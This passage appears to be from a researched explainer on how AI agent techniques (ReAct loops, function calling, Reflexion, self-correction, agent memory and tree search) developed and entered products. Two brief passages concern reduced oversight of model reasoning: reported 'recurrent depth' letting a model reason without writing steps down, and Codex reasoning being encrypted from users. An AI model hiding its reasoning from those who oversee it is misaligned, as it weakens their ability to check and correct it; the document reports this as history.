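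R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. After a round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had the model generate solutions, filtered them, and fine-tuned on the remaining ones and other data. It then ran a second round of reinforcement learning. The stage between the two rounds closely resembles STaR, but DeepSeek calls it rejection sampling, a general name for generating candidates and discarding the bad ones, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that the method came from STaR.

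### Reasoning between tool calls

Training of this kind spread quickly. In December 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that reinforcement learning on automatically checkable rewards had become the major new stage of training (quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog, 2025). Models trained this way also reached people who had never chosen a reasoning model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) announced a system, available to all users, that answers some requests quickly and thinks longer about others.

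Agents also continue reasoning between tool calls. When OpenAI launched its o3 model in April 2025, it said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model both how and when to use tools. A month later, Anthropic introduced Claude 4 models that could alternate between extended reasoning and tool use. In the login repair, such a model might read the tests and write down the mismatch in units before calling the editing tool. If the tests still fail, it reasons again, using the error message.

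The companies' announcements describe the behaviour and, for o3, the general kind of training. One can reasonably infer that their agents learned from rewards like R1's, since code comes with tests that a program can run, but neither announcement gives the details.

The original prompt is now unnecessary for these models. OpenAI advises developers to avoid telling its reasoning models to "think step by step", because they already do so.

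Even the written steps may become less important. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a TechCrunch story, based on reporting by The Information, that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth" to work partly outside the usual sequential reasoning. Geiping and colleagues published a design of this kind in 2025, in which the model runs its internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. This loosens the limit that Nye and colleagues identified in 2021 and lets a model do some of its intermediate work without writing it down. The reporting doesn't establish whether OpenAI drew on Geiping's design.

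## Is the loop in today's agents the one ReAct described?

In October 2022, researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct ("reasoning and acting"), a way of prompting a model to alternate written thoughts with actions. Current agents run a loop much like it, but the cycle of acting and reading the result is older than ReAct. ReAct added the thoughts between actions, which models now produce largely because of how companies train them. The clearest evidence that an agent derives from the paper comes from Alibaba, whose researchers write that they built theirs on ReAct.

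### Thoughts, actions and observations

Chain-of-thought prompting made a model reason, but gave it no way to look anything up. Other methods let a model act without writing out any reasoning. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined the two. The prompt contained a few worked examples in which a person had typed their thoughts alongside their actions, and the model continued in the same format.

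One of their tests was ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, reprint part of a worked example from the prompt, in which the player must put a spray bottle on the toilet. In shortened form, it goes like this:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Thought | I need to find a spray bottle, then put it on the toilet. It could be in a cabinet or on the countertop, so I'll start with cabinet 1. |
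| Action | Go to cabinet 1. |
| Observation | The cabinet contains a cloth, a bar of soap and a soap bottle. |
| Action | Go to cabinet 2. |
| Observation | The cabinet contains a spray bottle. |
| Thought | I've found the spray bottle. Next I need to take it. |
| Action | Take the spray bottle from cabinet 2. |

When the model plays, it writes the thoughts and actions, and the game supplies the observations. A thought changes nothing in the household, and the game replies "OK". The thought matters only because it becomes part of the text the model receives at the next step.

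Yao and colleagues describe this as enlarging the set of possible actions. If *A* is the set of actions the game accepts and *L* is the set of all possible texts, a ReAct agent chooses from *A* ∪ *L*. When it chooses a thought *â*ₜ from *L* at step *t*, the thought is added to its context, so *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *â*ₜ). When it chooses an ordinary action, the context gains both the action and the resulting observation. In the question-answering examples, a thought came before every action. In longer tasks such as ALFWorld, thoughts appeared only occasionally, wherever the model generated them.

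### How much the thoughts helped in 2022

The main experiments used PaLM, a Google model also used in the chain-of-thought paper, without further training. For comparison, Yao and colleagues made an "Act" prompt by deleting the thoughts from ReAct's worked examples, and a chain-of-thought prompt by deleting the actions and observations.

ReAct reports results on four benchmarks. HotpotQA questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and FEVER tasks require judging whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. On both, the model could search for an article, look up a phrase in it, or finish with an answer. ALFWorld had 134 test games. WebShop is a simulated online store with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must buy one that fits an instruction, such as a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140. The figures below are percentages of tasks completed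 correctly.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought only | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Act only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |
| Earlier systems trained for the task | 67.5 | 89.5 | 37 | 29.1 |

Adding thoughts raised scores by only about two points on the Wikipedia tasks, but by much more on the longer ones. The ALFWorld scores are for the best of several attempts. ReAct averaged 57% there over six versions of the prompt, and its worst version scored 48%, higher than the best Act version. ReAct also outperformed BUTLER on ALFWorld, a system trained on about 100,000 expert games for each type of task. On WebShop, human experts completed 59.6% of the tasks.

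On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than reasoning alone (chain-of-thought). Yao and colleagues read 200 of the two methods' answers and found that invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's. But ReAct made more reasoning errors (47% of its failures, against 16%), and often got stuck repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% of its failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. The best method they tested on HotpotQA combined the two and scored 35.1%. If ReAct didn't finish within seven steps, the model wrote 21 chains of thought and took the most common answer.

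### What ReAct added

The Act prompt already produces an agent loop. Yao and colleagues note that it loosely resembles WebGPT, which OpenAI built in 2021 to answer questions by browsing the web. WebGPT had no explicit reasoning step and learned from costly human feedback. In May 2022, AI21 Labs described MRKL, a design in which a language model passes parts of a question to separate modules, such as a calculator.

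Two Google robotics projects came closer. In SayCan, a language model proposed actions and a second model reranked them according to what the robot could do in its surroundings. Inner Monologue, published in July 2022, three months before ReAct, also fed information about the environment back to the language model while the robot worked. Yao and colleagues describe Inner Monologue as the first closed loop of this kind they know of, and write that ReAct builds on it.

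The ReAct paper argues, however, that Inner Monologue contained little real reasoning, because its "monologue" was limited to the state of the environment and what remained to be done. To test whether this mattered, the researchers wrote ALFWorld prompts with thoughts in that narrower style. The best of these scored 53%, compared with ReAct's 71%. This is evidence that freer thoughts help, but it doesn't show how the original Inner Monologue system would have performed, because the same researchers designed both sets of prompts and neither was tested on a robot.

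ReAct's contribution was therefore the free-form thought inside the loop. The model could use a thought to break up a goal, apply common sense (such as where spray bottles are usually kept), track progress or change a plan that wasn't working. Yao and colleagues also showed that one to six worked examples were enough to get this behaviour in several different tasks, where earlier systems had needed a lot of training data.

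### From parsed text to tool calls

Developers could use ReAct almost immediately. Chase (2025), in *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, dates LangChain's first code to about October 2022, the month the ReAct paper appeared. LangChain named one of its early agent types "zero-shot-react-description" and kept its code in a folder named "mrkl", which is good evidence that it drew on both ReAct and MRKL. Lower prices also made such loops attractive, because a loop makes many requests to a model. Willison (2023) relayed Matt Webb's observation that a 90% cut in the price of ChatGPT's model had made this use far more affordable.

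These early agents depended on the model to write in the right format. The software searched the model's text for a line beginning with "Action", ran the named tool and pasted in the result as an observation. This is fragile because the model can keep writing after an action and invent the observation itself. In the prompt for Ark, his small teaching agent based on ReAct, Valente tells the model to stop after one action and never to include an observation. He first tried two open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family, but they did poorly when a task required them to follow the format strictly, and he switched to a commercial OpenAI model.

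OpenAI's plugins gave ChatGPT tools in March 2023. OpenAI said that the model saw documentation for each plugin the user had enabled and could call the plugin as needed, but it published little about what happened between those two steps. Two months later, Rickard (2023), in *The ChatGPT Plugin Specification*, guessed that plugins might work like Toolformer, a method for training a model to call tools, or use something custom. Outsiders had too little information to establish even that plugins resembled ReAct.

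OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (June 2023) announced models fine-tuned to recognise when a request needed a function and to reply with the function's inputs in JSON, a standard format for structured data. This was an early form of the tool calls that agents use now. Developers no longer had to teach the format with worked examples or search for the action in ordinary prose.

On the day OpenAI launched function calling, Willison (2023) called it "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern" with models fine-tuned for it. That is a fair description of the loop, but it omits ReAct's reasoning steps, called thoughts. A function call contains a name and inputs, and OpenAI's announcement includes no instruction for the model to reason before making one. Unless a developer added such an instruction, function calling was closer to the Act prompt that Yao and colleagues had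 used as their baseline.

Function calling is also weak evidence of descent from ReAct. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the paper. It does refer to plugins, and two of the three people who wrote it, Atty Eleti and Logan Kilpatrick, had also contributed to the plugins launch. OpenAI later hired Shunyu Yao, ReAct's first author. Latent Space, a podcast and newsletter for AI engineers, discussed the hire around the time of o1's release in September 2024, more than a year after function calling was released. Yao may have influenced OpenAI's later agents, but his hiring doesn't explain function calling.

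With reasoning models, the loop includes thoughts again. In Bolin's example from Codex, the model's response contains a reasoning item followed by a tool call. Codex runs the command, then sends the model the reasoning, the call and the command's output, in that order. This sequence matches ReAct's thought, action and observation almost exactly, and the thought stays in the context, as in ReAct.

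But a person can no longer read all of the agent's reasoning. Yao and colleagues presented readable thoughts as a major advantage of ReAct, and suggested that a user could correct an agent mid-task by editing one. Codex receives only a short summary of the reasoning and an encrypted version that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt. A user can still interrupt Codex with a new instruction, but can't edit the reasoning that led to a mistake.

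### ReAct as a training format

Besides prompting, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 ReAct runs that had ended in correct answers, an approach they compare to STaR. When only prompted with examples, these smaller models had done worse with ReAct than with any of the other three methods tested on HotpotQA. After fine-tuning, ReAct was the best of the four, and a fine-tuned model with 62 billion parameters outperformed every prompting method on the 540-billion-parameter version. They end the paper by suggesting that more training data and reinforcement learning could produce stronger agents.

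Alibaba's Tongyi Lab has published two detailed accounts of training agents this way. Li, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *WebSailor*, write that they adopt ReAct as their agent's framework. The agent can search the web and visit pages, and each training run has the form

(τ₀, *a*₀, *o*₀, τ₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, τ*ₜ*, *aₜ*)

where τ is a thought, *a* an action and *o* an observation, and the last action is the final answer. They made these runs in several steps:

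1. An existing open reasoning model solved difficult search questions, writing its own long thoughts along the way.
2. The researchers kept its actions and observations but threw away the thoughts, which were so long that a run with dozens of tool calls could overflow the context window.
3. A second model wrote a short new thought for each step to justify the action taken.
4. The researchers kept only runs that reached the correct answer, used more than five tool calls and fitted within 32,000 tokens.

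They then fine-tuned their models on just over 2,000 of these runs. They left the observations out of the training calculation because the agent has to learn to write thoughts and actions, not web pages. After fine-tuning, they trained the models with reinforcement learning.

The third step departs from ReAct. In ReAct, the model writes a thought before it acts, so the thought can influence the action. Here, the training data uses ReAct's format, but the second model wrote each thought as an explanation, already knowing the action and the observation that followed. The trained agent then learns to write thoughts of this kind before it acts.

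*Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a later, larger project from the same lab, an agent that researches a question online and writes a report. Its design is "fundamentally based on the vanilla ReAct" framework, and it uses the same notation for a run. Its training had more stages than WebSailor's. Before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the team continued training the base model on large amounts of synthetic agent data, including plans, reasoning and decisions about what to do next.

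The Tongyi team writes that it chose ReAct's simple loop over more elaborate designs because it expected complicated prompts and rigid structures to become obsolete as models improved. The report cites *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that general methods that make use of more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise.

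This is about as strong as public evidence of descent from a paper gets, because the developers name the paper, reproduce its structure and give their reasons for using it. But the two accounts come from one lab and share a notation, so they're better treated as one case. They also don't show that OpenAI or Anthropic trained their agents on ReAct runs. The team says it chose ReAct for its simplicity, so it would plausibly have arrived at a similar loop without the paper.

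Even Tongyi DeepResearch doesn't always use the original loop. In a second mode, the agent keeps a running report instead of its whole history, so that long tasks don't fill the context window. At each step it receives only the question, the latest report, and its most recent action and observation. It then updates the report, writes a thought and chooses the next action. Thoughts, actions and observations still alternate, but the agent loses anything it leaves out of the report.

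### What the source code shows

Studies of source code have found loops of this general kind in most coding agents. Rombaut studied 13 agents and classified seven as built mainly around a sequential ReAct loop: Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenCode, Cline, OpenHands, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent. The other six include Agentless, which follows a fixed series of steps, and Aider, in which the user starts each round of edits. Eleven of the 13 combine at least two kinds of loop. AutoCodeRover, for example, has separate phases for searching and for writing a fix, each with a smaller loop inside it.

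Barbaste and colleagues go further and describe all 11 systems they studied as variations on ReAct. Nine of them, including Claude Code and Codex, have a fairly plain cycle of actions and observations, even though none of the 11 imports LangChain. Five of Rombaut's seven ReAct agents are among these nine, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

The ReAct label is also used rather loosely. Barbaste and colleagues count Aider as a variation on ReAct, but they report that it has no tool-call loop. Aider applies the model's edits, checks for errors, runs tests, and sends any problems back to the model. This is a feedback loop, but the model doesn't choose actions in the way ReAct describes.

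You usually can't tell ReAct from Act by reading an agent's source code. The core of mini-swe-agent, for example, is a bare agent loop that would work whether or not the model wrote any reasoning before each command. That reasoning comes from the prompt or from training, so studying the loop alone mainly reveals the part that existed before ReAct.

Ark has a documented link to the ReAct paper, but the history it sends back to the model mainly records tools, their inputs and their outputs, so earlier thoughts apparently don't carry over. Codex does send earlier reasoning back, which makes it closer to the paper on this point, even though it has no documented link to the paper and OpenAI's account of the Codex loop never mentions ReAct.

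Commercial agents have also changed the loop to make it faster and more reliable. ReAct takes one action at a time. Claude Code, at least in the version that leaked in March 2026, can run several tool calls at once if they only read files, but it runs edits one after another. Gemini CLI also runs tools in parallel and lets the model mark a call that must wait for the previous one.

Several agents now guard against the repetition that Yao and colleagues saw on HotpotQA. Gemini CLI stops after five identical tool calls, and OpenCode asks the user what to do after three. Yao and colleagues suspected that the model repeated itself because it always chose the most probable next token, and suggested that a better way of selecting tokens might help. In these products, the scaffold instead detects the repetition, whatever its cause.

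### Were the thoughts doing the work?

Verma and colleagues argue that ReAct's success in ALFWorld had little to do with reasoning between actions. In their view, the model mostly copied worked examples that closely resembled the test task. ALFWorld has six types of task, such as heating an object or putting two objects somewhere, and the original prompt always included two examples of the same type as the test task.

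In spring 2024, researchers changed only the examples. They moved all the thoughts to the beginning, replaced them with a stock phrase that gave no information about the task, or used two examples of a different type of task. The table gives the percentage of games each model won.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
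| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Stock phrase instead of thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Examples of a different task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

In the last row, all four models failed almost completely when neither example matched the test, even though many of the same actions work in every ALFWorld task. Even replacing household words in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 27.6% to 1.6%, although GPT-3.5 Instruct did slightly better with the synonyms.

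The evidence against the thoughts is more mixed. The three OpenAI models did better when all the thoughts came at the start, which is a serious problem for the claim that reasoning has to alternate with action. But Claude 3 Opus, the best of the four models with the original prompt, fell from 56.6% to 30% when the content was removed from the thoughts, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that content barely matters. Verma and colleagues tested Opus and GPT-4 on only 60 games each, so small differences in those models' results may be chance, but Opus's drop amounts to about 16 games.

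The similarity between the examples and the task also can't explain why ReAct beat Act in the original experiments. Yao and colleagues made both prompts from the same games, so the examples were equally similar to the task and only the thoughts differed. The objection is much stronger against the idea that ReAct gave models a general ability to plan, because a model with that ability shouldn't need an example of the same kind of task.

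In every version tested, the model still took an action, received an observation and chose its next action. The results are therefore evidence about the thoughts and about how much a prompted model depends on its examples, and they don't count against the loop that most coding agents use.

Current agents don't depend on examples in the same way. The initial Codex prompt that Bolin describes contains instructions, tool definitions, details of the user's computer and the user's request, but no pair of solved tasks chosen to match that request. Codex's model learned to use tools in training, so the weakness that Verma and colleagues found largely doesn't apply.

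Whether the thoughts help a trained agent is a separate question. Rombaut cites a 2025 study by Bouzenia and Pradel of three software agents, in which a thought and the action after it disagreed in 0.5% to 4.8% of steps. These mismatches were strongly associated with failure. This suggests that thoughts and actions are usually connected in these agents, but it doesn't show that the thoughts cause the good actions, since a difficult task could produce both a mismatch and a failure. Replacing the thoughts with a stock phrase, as Verma and colleagues did, would test this more directly.

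Agents may also now depend on similar examples in their training data rather than in the prompt. Li and colleagues report that earlier open-source web agents scored close to zero on the English version of BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are very hard to find online. They attribute the low scores to training on questions that needed a single search or had a clear path to the answer. They trained their own agents on deliberately vague questions with no obvious starting point, and these agents did better than all the open-source agents they compared. But they also changed the training method, so the improvement can't be attributed to similarity alone.

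## What became of Reflexion and other methods of self-correction?

A ReAct agent that fails a task begins its next attempt with no record of what went wrong. Reflexion, from March 2023, has the model write a short lesson after each failure and gives it that lesson before the next attempt. Commercial agents now check and repair their work, mostly without writing a separate lesson. In 2026 several also began turning past sessions into stored memory, which broadly resembles Reflexion but differs in most details.

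### A lesson after each failure

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, describe a cycle of five steps:

1. The actor, a model working from a ReAct or chain-of-thought prompt, attempts the task.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt. It can be a program, a fixed rule or another model.
3. If the attempt failed, a model receives the record of it, the score and any earlier lessons, and writes a new lesson.
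4. The scaffold stores the lesson, keeping only the last one to three so that they fit in the context window.
5. The task restarts from the beginning, with the stored lessons in the actor's prompt.

Shinn and colleagues call the method "verbal" reinforcement learning because it puts a lesson in the prompt instead of adjusting the model's weights.

In one game of ALFWorld, the simulated household, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up a mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then went to desk 2, wrote that it had found a lamp there, and failed when it tried to use it. In its lesson, it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp first and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and turned on the lamp. It still took the mug first, so the useful part of the lesson was probably the lamp's location. Knowing the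 location helped only because the second attempt took place in the same room.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), also from March 2023, had one model write a draft, criticise it and revise it, for up to four rounds. The method needs no evaluator and no restart. It worked well where quality was a matter of taste or thoroughness. GPT-4's preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, but its maths score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, because the model seldom noticed its errors. For 94% of the maths problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good.

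### Where the feedback came from

Reflexion's results depended heavily on the evaluator, which differed for each kind of task. The scores below are percentages of tasks completed correctly, using models from 2023 or earlier.

| Task | Source of feedback | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 games | The game reported success; a fixed rule flagged repeated actions and attempts of more than 30 actions | about 75 | 97 |
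| HotpotQA, 100 questions (GPT-4 with ReAct) | Comparison with the correct answer | 39 | 51 |
| HumanEval, short Python problems | Up to six tests that the model wrote itself | 80 | 91 |
| MBPP, another set of Python problems | The same | 80 | 77 |

The HotpotQA feedback is unrealistic because a user who already had the correct answer wouldn't need the agent. HumanEval is a fairer benchmark, but the tests the model writes for itself can be wrong. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were faulty, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues attribute the lower MBPP score to this difference.

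Reflexion also tested the method with parts removed, using 50 hard programming problems in Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. With lessons but no tests it solved 52%, because it kept changing programs that were already correct. With tests but no lessons it solved 60%, and with both it solved 68%. This suggests that lessons and tests are useful only together, though the gain over GPT-4 alone was just four problems.

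Reflexion also had clear failures. On WebShop, the simulated store, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the agent wasn't improving or writing helpful lessons. A weaker open model, StarChat-beta, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without the method.

### Can a model find its own mistakes?

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, October 2023) tested whether models could correct themselves without being given the correct answers. Models answered a question, reviewed their answer and then answered again. On a sample of 200 GSM8K problems, GPT-4's score fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on a multiple-choice test of common sense. When the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop, GPT-4's GSM8K score rose to 97.5%.

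Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference. Suppose a model gets a share *p* of its answers right, then spoils a share *s* of those and fixes a share *f* of the wrong ones. Its new accuracy is

*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

which is higher than *p* only if *f*/*s* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). For a model that is right 95.5% of the time, that ratio is about 21, so spoiling 1% of the right answers cancels out fixing 21% of the wrong ones. An evaluator with the correct answers makes *s* zero, and revision can then only help.

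Huang and colleagues name Reflexion among the methods that relied on correct answers. That is a fair objection to its HotpotQA result but not to its HumanEval result, where the model wrote its own tests. They also recommend using external feedback, such as unit tests, wherever it's available, so their results support the way coding agents work today.

Huang and colleagues criticize the prompts in Self-Refine. In one of its experiments, a model had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't clearly say that it must use all of them. When Huang's team added that instruction, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts in its first draft, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

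### Training models to correct themselves

Google DeepMind researchers then tried to train models to correct their own mistakes. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, began with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which solved 52.6% of a set of competition maths problems on its first attempt and 41.4% on its second. On the second attempt, it changed wrong answers to right ones on 4.6% of the problems and right answers to wrong ones on 15.8%.

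Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning on successful corrections, as STaR does, made self-correction slightly worse. When they added examples in which a right answer stayed the same, the model learned to change almost none of its answers, and its second attempts were only 0.4 points better than its first. They found two problems with such training. The examples contained an older model's mistakes, which differed from those the trained model made. Training also tended to produce a good first answer followed by a revision that changed little.

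SCoRe uses reinforcement learning to train a model on the mistakes it currently makes. The first stage rewards good second attempts while keeping first attempts close to the original model's. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improving between them. After this training, second attempts scored 4.4 points higher than first attempts. The experiments used Gemini models, but that doesn't establish that Google trained its released models this way.

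Reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 also learned to reconsider their steps. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps in eight reasoning models, including a version of R1. They marked each place where a chain of thought reached a possible answer, and counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection. Over 90% of the reflections did not change the answer, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

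This measure leaves out corrections made before the first answer, such as a "wait" in the middle of a calculation, so it understates self-correction. Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on chains of thought with either one or six possible answers. Training on the longer chains raised accuracy by about four points, nearly all of it from better first answers.

Models may also do poorly when they write a lesson and try again. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) tested models on open-ended tasks, including writing questions for a psychological test without copying existing ones. Every model improved after reflecting, but across 567 attempts, models repeated the original type of failure 85% of the time. Reasoning models did no better than others, and a bare instruction to retry worked about as well as some of the reflection prompts. Stronger models may have more trouble correcting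 their errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors.

Some researchers now use written lessons as training material. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites Reflexion and Self-Refine as predecessors, but objects that in both, the model that failed also writes the criticism, so it rarely contradicts a plausible but wrong tool result. In the paper's alternative, nine models first work in simulated services, where tools fail in ways taken from real error messages. Another model then compares successful and failed runs and writes recovery rules.

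The researchers then return a failed run to the point of its first error, give an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model the relevant rule, and keep the continuations that complete the task. They delete the rule before fine-tuning on these examples, so the model learns to recover without it. The agent at the invented company Larch similarly stopped needing its failure notes. Here the link to Reflexion is documented, but the work is a university project, not a product.

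### What products kept

Of the 11 systems that Barbaste and colleagues studied, only Aider has a main loop built around reflection. By default, it sends errors and failed tests back to the model up to three times. Barbaste and colleagues judge that research on self-correction has otherwise "stayed largely in the academic literature".

Aider's code calls this message a reflection, but it consists of software-generated error reports. It is therefore closer to the version of Reflexion that ran tests but wrote no lessons, which did not improve GPT-4's results on the Rust problems. Such feedback may work better now because a reasoning model can use its chain of thought to work out the cause of a failure before editing. A separate step for writing the lesson would then add little.

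This judgement seems to conflict with Rombaut's description of Reflexion as foundational, largely because the two differ on what counts as Reflexion. After a failed test, coding agents usually continue from the current files, whereas Reflexion starts over with a written lesson from the failure. Tests that a model writes for itself may also matter less than they did in 2023. Rombaut cites a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues in which prompts that added or removed testing changed results by at most 2.6 points.

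Several products have moved the check to when the agent is about to finish. The open-source agent Hermes rejects a final answer if the model has changed code without producing fresh evidence that the change works. Codex has a "Stop" hook, which lets a user's script block the agent from finishing, for example while any test fails.

Other products use a second model to decide whether the work is done. Claude Code and Codex both have a /goal command that keeps the agent working until a stated condition holds. According to the engineer Addy Osmani, a separate small model in Claude Code checks the condition after every turn, because a model is "way too nice" when it grades its own work. Anthropic sells developers a similar feature called outcomes. *New in Claude Managed Agents* explains that the developer writes a rubric and a separate grader applies it to the agent's output.

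These judges do the job of Reflexion's evaluator. They keep a model from grading its own work, but a second model without outside evidence may have the same trouble finding errors that Huang and colleagues saw. Osmani's example of a good condition is that all the tests in one folder pass and an automatic code check finds no problems, which lets the judge rely on test results instead of its own assessment of the code.

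### Memory from past sessions

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May on another Anthropic feature, "dreaming", which analyses past sessions from several agents and reorganises their memory. Anthropic says it can reveal recurring mistakes, which sounds very much like Reflexion. Codex and Gemini CLI also draw on past sessions. The table compares all three, using Barbaste and colleagues' account of the two coding agents and The Decoder's account of dreaming.

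| System | What it reads | What happens to the text it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | One failed attempt, its score and earlier lessons | It goes into the prompt for the next attempt at the same task |
| Codex | Recent sessions | A subagent without network access merges it into stored memories, which Codex adds to new sessions |
| Gemini CLI | Finished sessions | It waits in an inbox until the user reviews it |
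| Dreaming | An existing memory and up to 100 past sessions | It becomes a new memory, and the old one stays intact |

All four turn experience into text for later use without changing the model's weights. But Reflexion acts when an attempt is judged to have failed, while dreaming also collects successful workflows and a team's preferences. These products also need more general lessons, because the next task is usually different. A note that the lamp is on desk 1 would be useless in another house. Mistakes in memory can also last longer. Reflexion soon discards old lessons, but a false memory in Codex could affect many later sessions. The inbox in Gemini CLI gives users a chance to catch such mistakes.

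ExpeL, an agent that Dong and colleagues describe as retrieving insights from across tasks, resembles these features more closely than Reflexion does. Barbaste and colleagues point to MemGPT, which moves information between the context window and outside storage, as research background to agent memory. A developer could get closer to Reflexion by combining Anthropic's outcomes and memory features, so that a grader finds the failure and the agent records what it learned.

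The evidence therefore supports a general resemblance to Reflexion but doesn't show that Reflexion was the source. OpenAI hired Shunyu Yao, who co-wrote both ReAct and Reflexion, so people there very probably knew the method when they built Codex's memory. They could also have started from the more ordinary problem Osmani describes, which is that the model retains nothing between runs, so anything it will need again has to be on disk.

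## Why did tree search and classical planners not become standard?

An agent that reruns tests or writes lessons still follows one line of work at a time. Tree search instead generates several possible next steps, scores them and continues from the best. A classical planner is a conventional program that computes a sequence of actions to solve a formally described problem. In 2023, researchers combined each method with language models and reported large gains on puzzles, but few commercial agents seem to use either. Cost is part of the reason, though the difficulty of scoring half-finished work probably matters more. Since late 2024, reasoning models have also learned to explore alternatives within a single chain of thought.

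### A tree for four numbers

Shunyu Yao was first author on both ReAct and *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), the best-known work on tree search with language models. In that paper, GPT-4 played the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 wrote three equations in a row and couldn't take any of them back. In about 60% of its attempts, the first equation had already ruined the game. The tree version worked like this:

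1. The model proposes several first equations. One might be 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. The model rates each set of remaining numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" to turn into 24. It does this three times per set.
3. The scaffold keeps the five best sets and drops the rest.
4. The model proposes new equations from each of the five, and the cycle repeats until the third equation.

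The test used 100 fairly hard games.

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| Most common answer from 100 chains | 9% |
| At least one correct answer in 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree that keeps one set per step | 45% |
| Tree that keeps five sets per step | 74% |

The jump from 4% to 74% is a misleading measure of what the tree adds, because the tree generated about 80 times as much text as one chain. The 49% from a hundred chains is a fairer comparison, because the chains used about 6,700 tokens per game and the tree used 5,500, although the tree cost more ($0.74 against $0.47). The search therefore helped beyond the effect of generating more text.

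Tree search helped much less on tasks that GPT-4 already did well. On 100 GSM8K problems, a simple tree raised the score from 86% to 90%. In a creative writing test, passages written with tree search averaged 7.56 out of 10 for coherence, while single drafts that GPT-4 revised up to five times averaged 7.67.

The Game of 24 also suits search unusually well. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) puts the number of distinct expressions for any four numbers at nearly 13,000, so an ordinary program could try them all.

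### Counting the calls

Suppose the model proposes eight equations per call and each rating takes a separate call. The first step then needs one proposal and 24 ratings, or 25 calls. The second and third steps each start from five sets, so they need 125 calls apiece, which makes 275 in total. More generally, a tree with *T* steps that keeps *b* states, proposes *k* continuations from each and rates every continuation *v* times needs

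(1 + (*T* − 1)*b*)(1 + *kv*)

calls. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gives figures for the actual experiment that lead to nearly the same total: about 70 nodes with four calls each, or 280.

One long chain needs a single call. The tree's calls are short, and many can run at the same time, but the second step can't start until the first step's ratings are finished. Even with unlimited computers, the user waits for six rounds of calls.

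### Searching over actions

Tree of Thoughts explores only text. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, extended the idea to agents that act. Their method, LATS, adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's AlphaGo used to play Go:

1. Starting from the beginning of the task, the scaffold follows the most promising branch to its end.
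2. The model proposes several next actions, typically five. The environment carries out each one and returns an observation.
3. The model scores each result. An action also gets credit if the model proposed it more than once.
4. The scaffold continues from the best-scoring action until the attempt succeeds or fails.
5. The outcome updates the value of every step on that path. After a failure, the model also writes a lesson, as in Reflexion.

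To choose a branch in the first step, the scaffold calculates

UCT(*s*) = *V*(*s*) + *w*√(ln *N*(*p*) / *N*(*s*))

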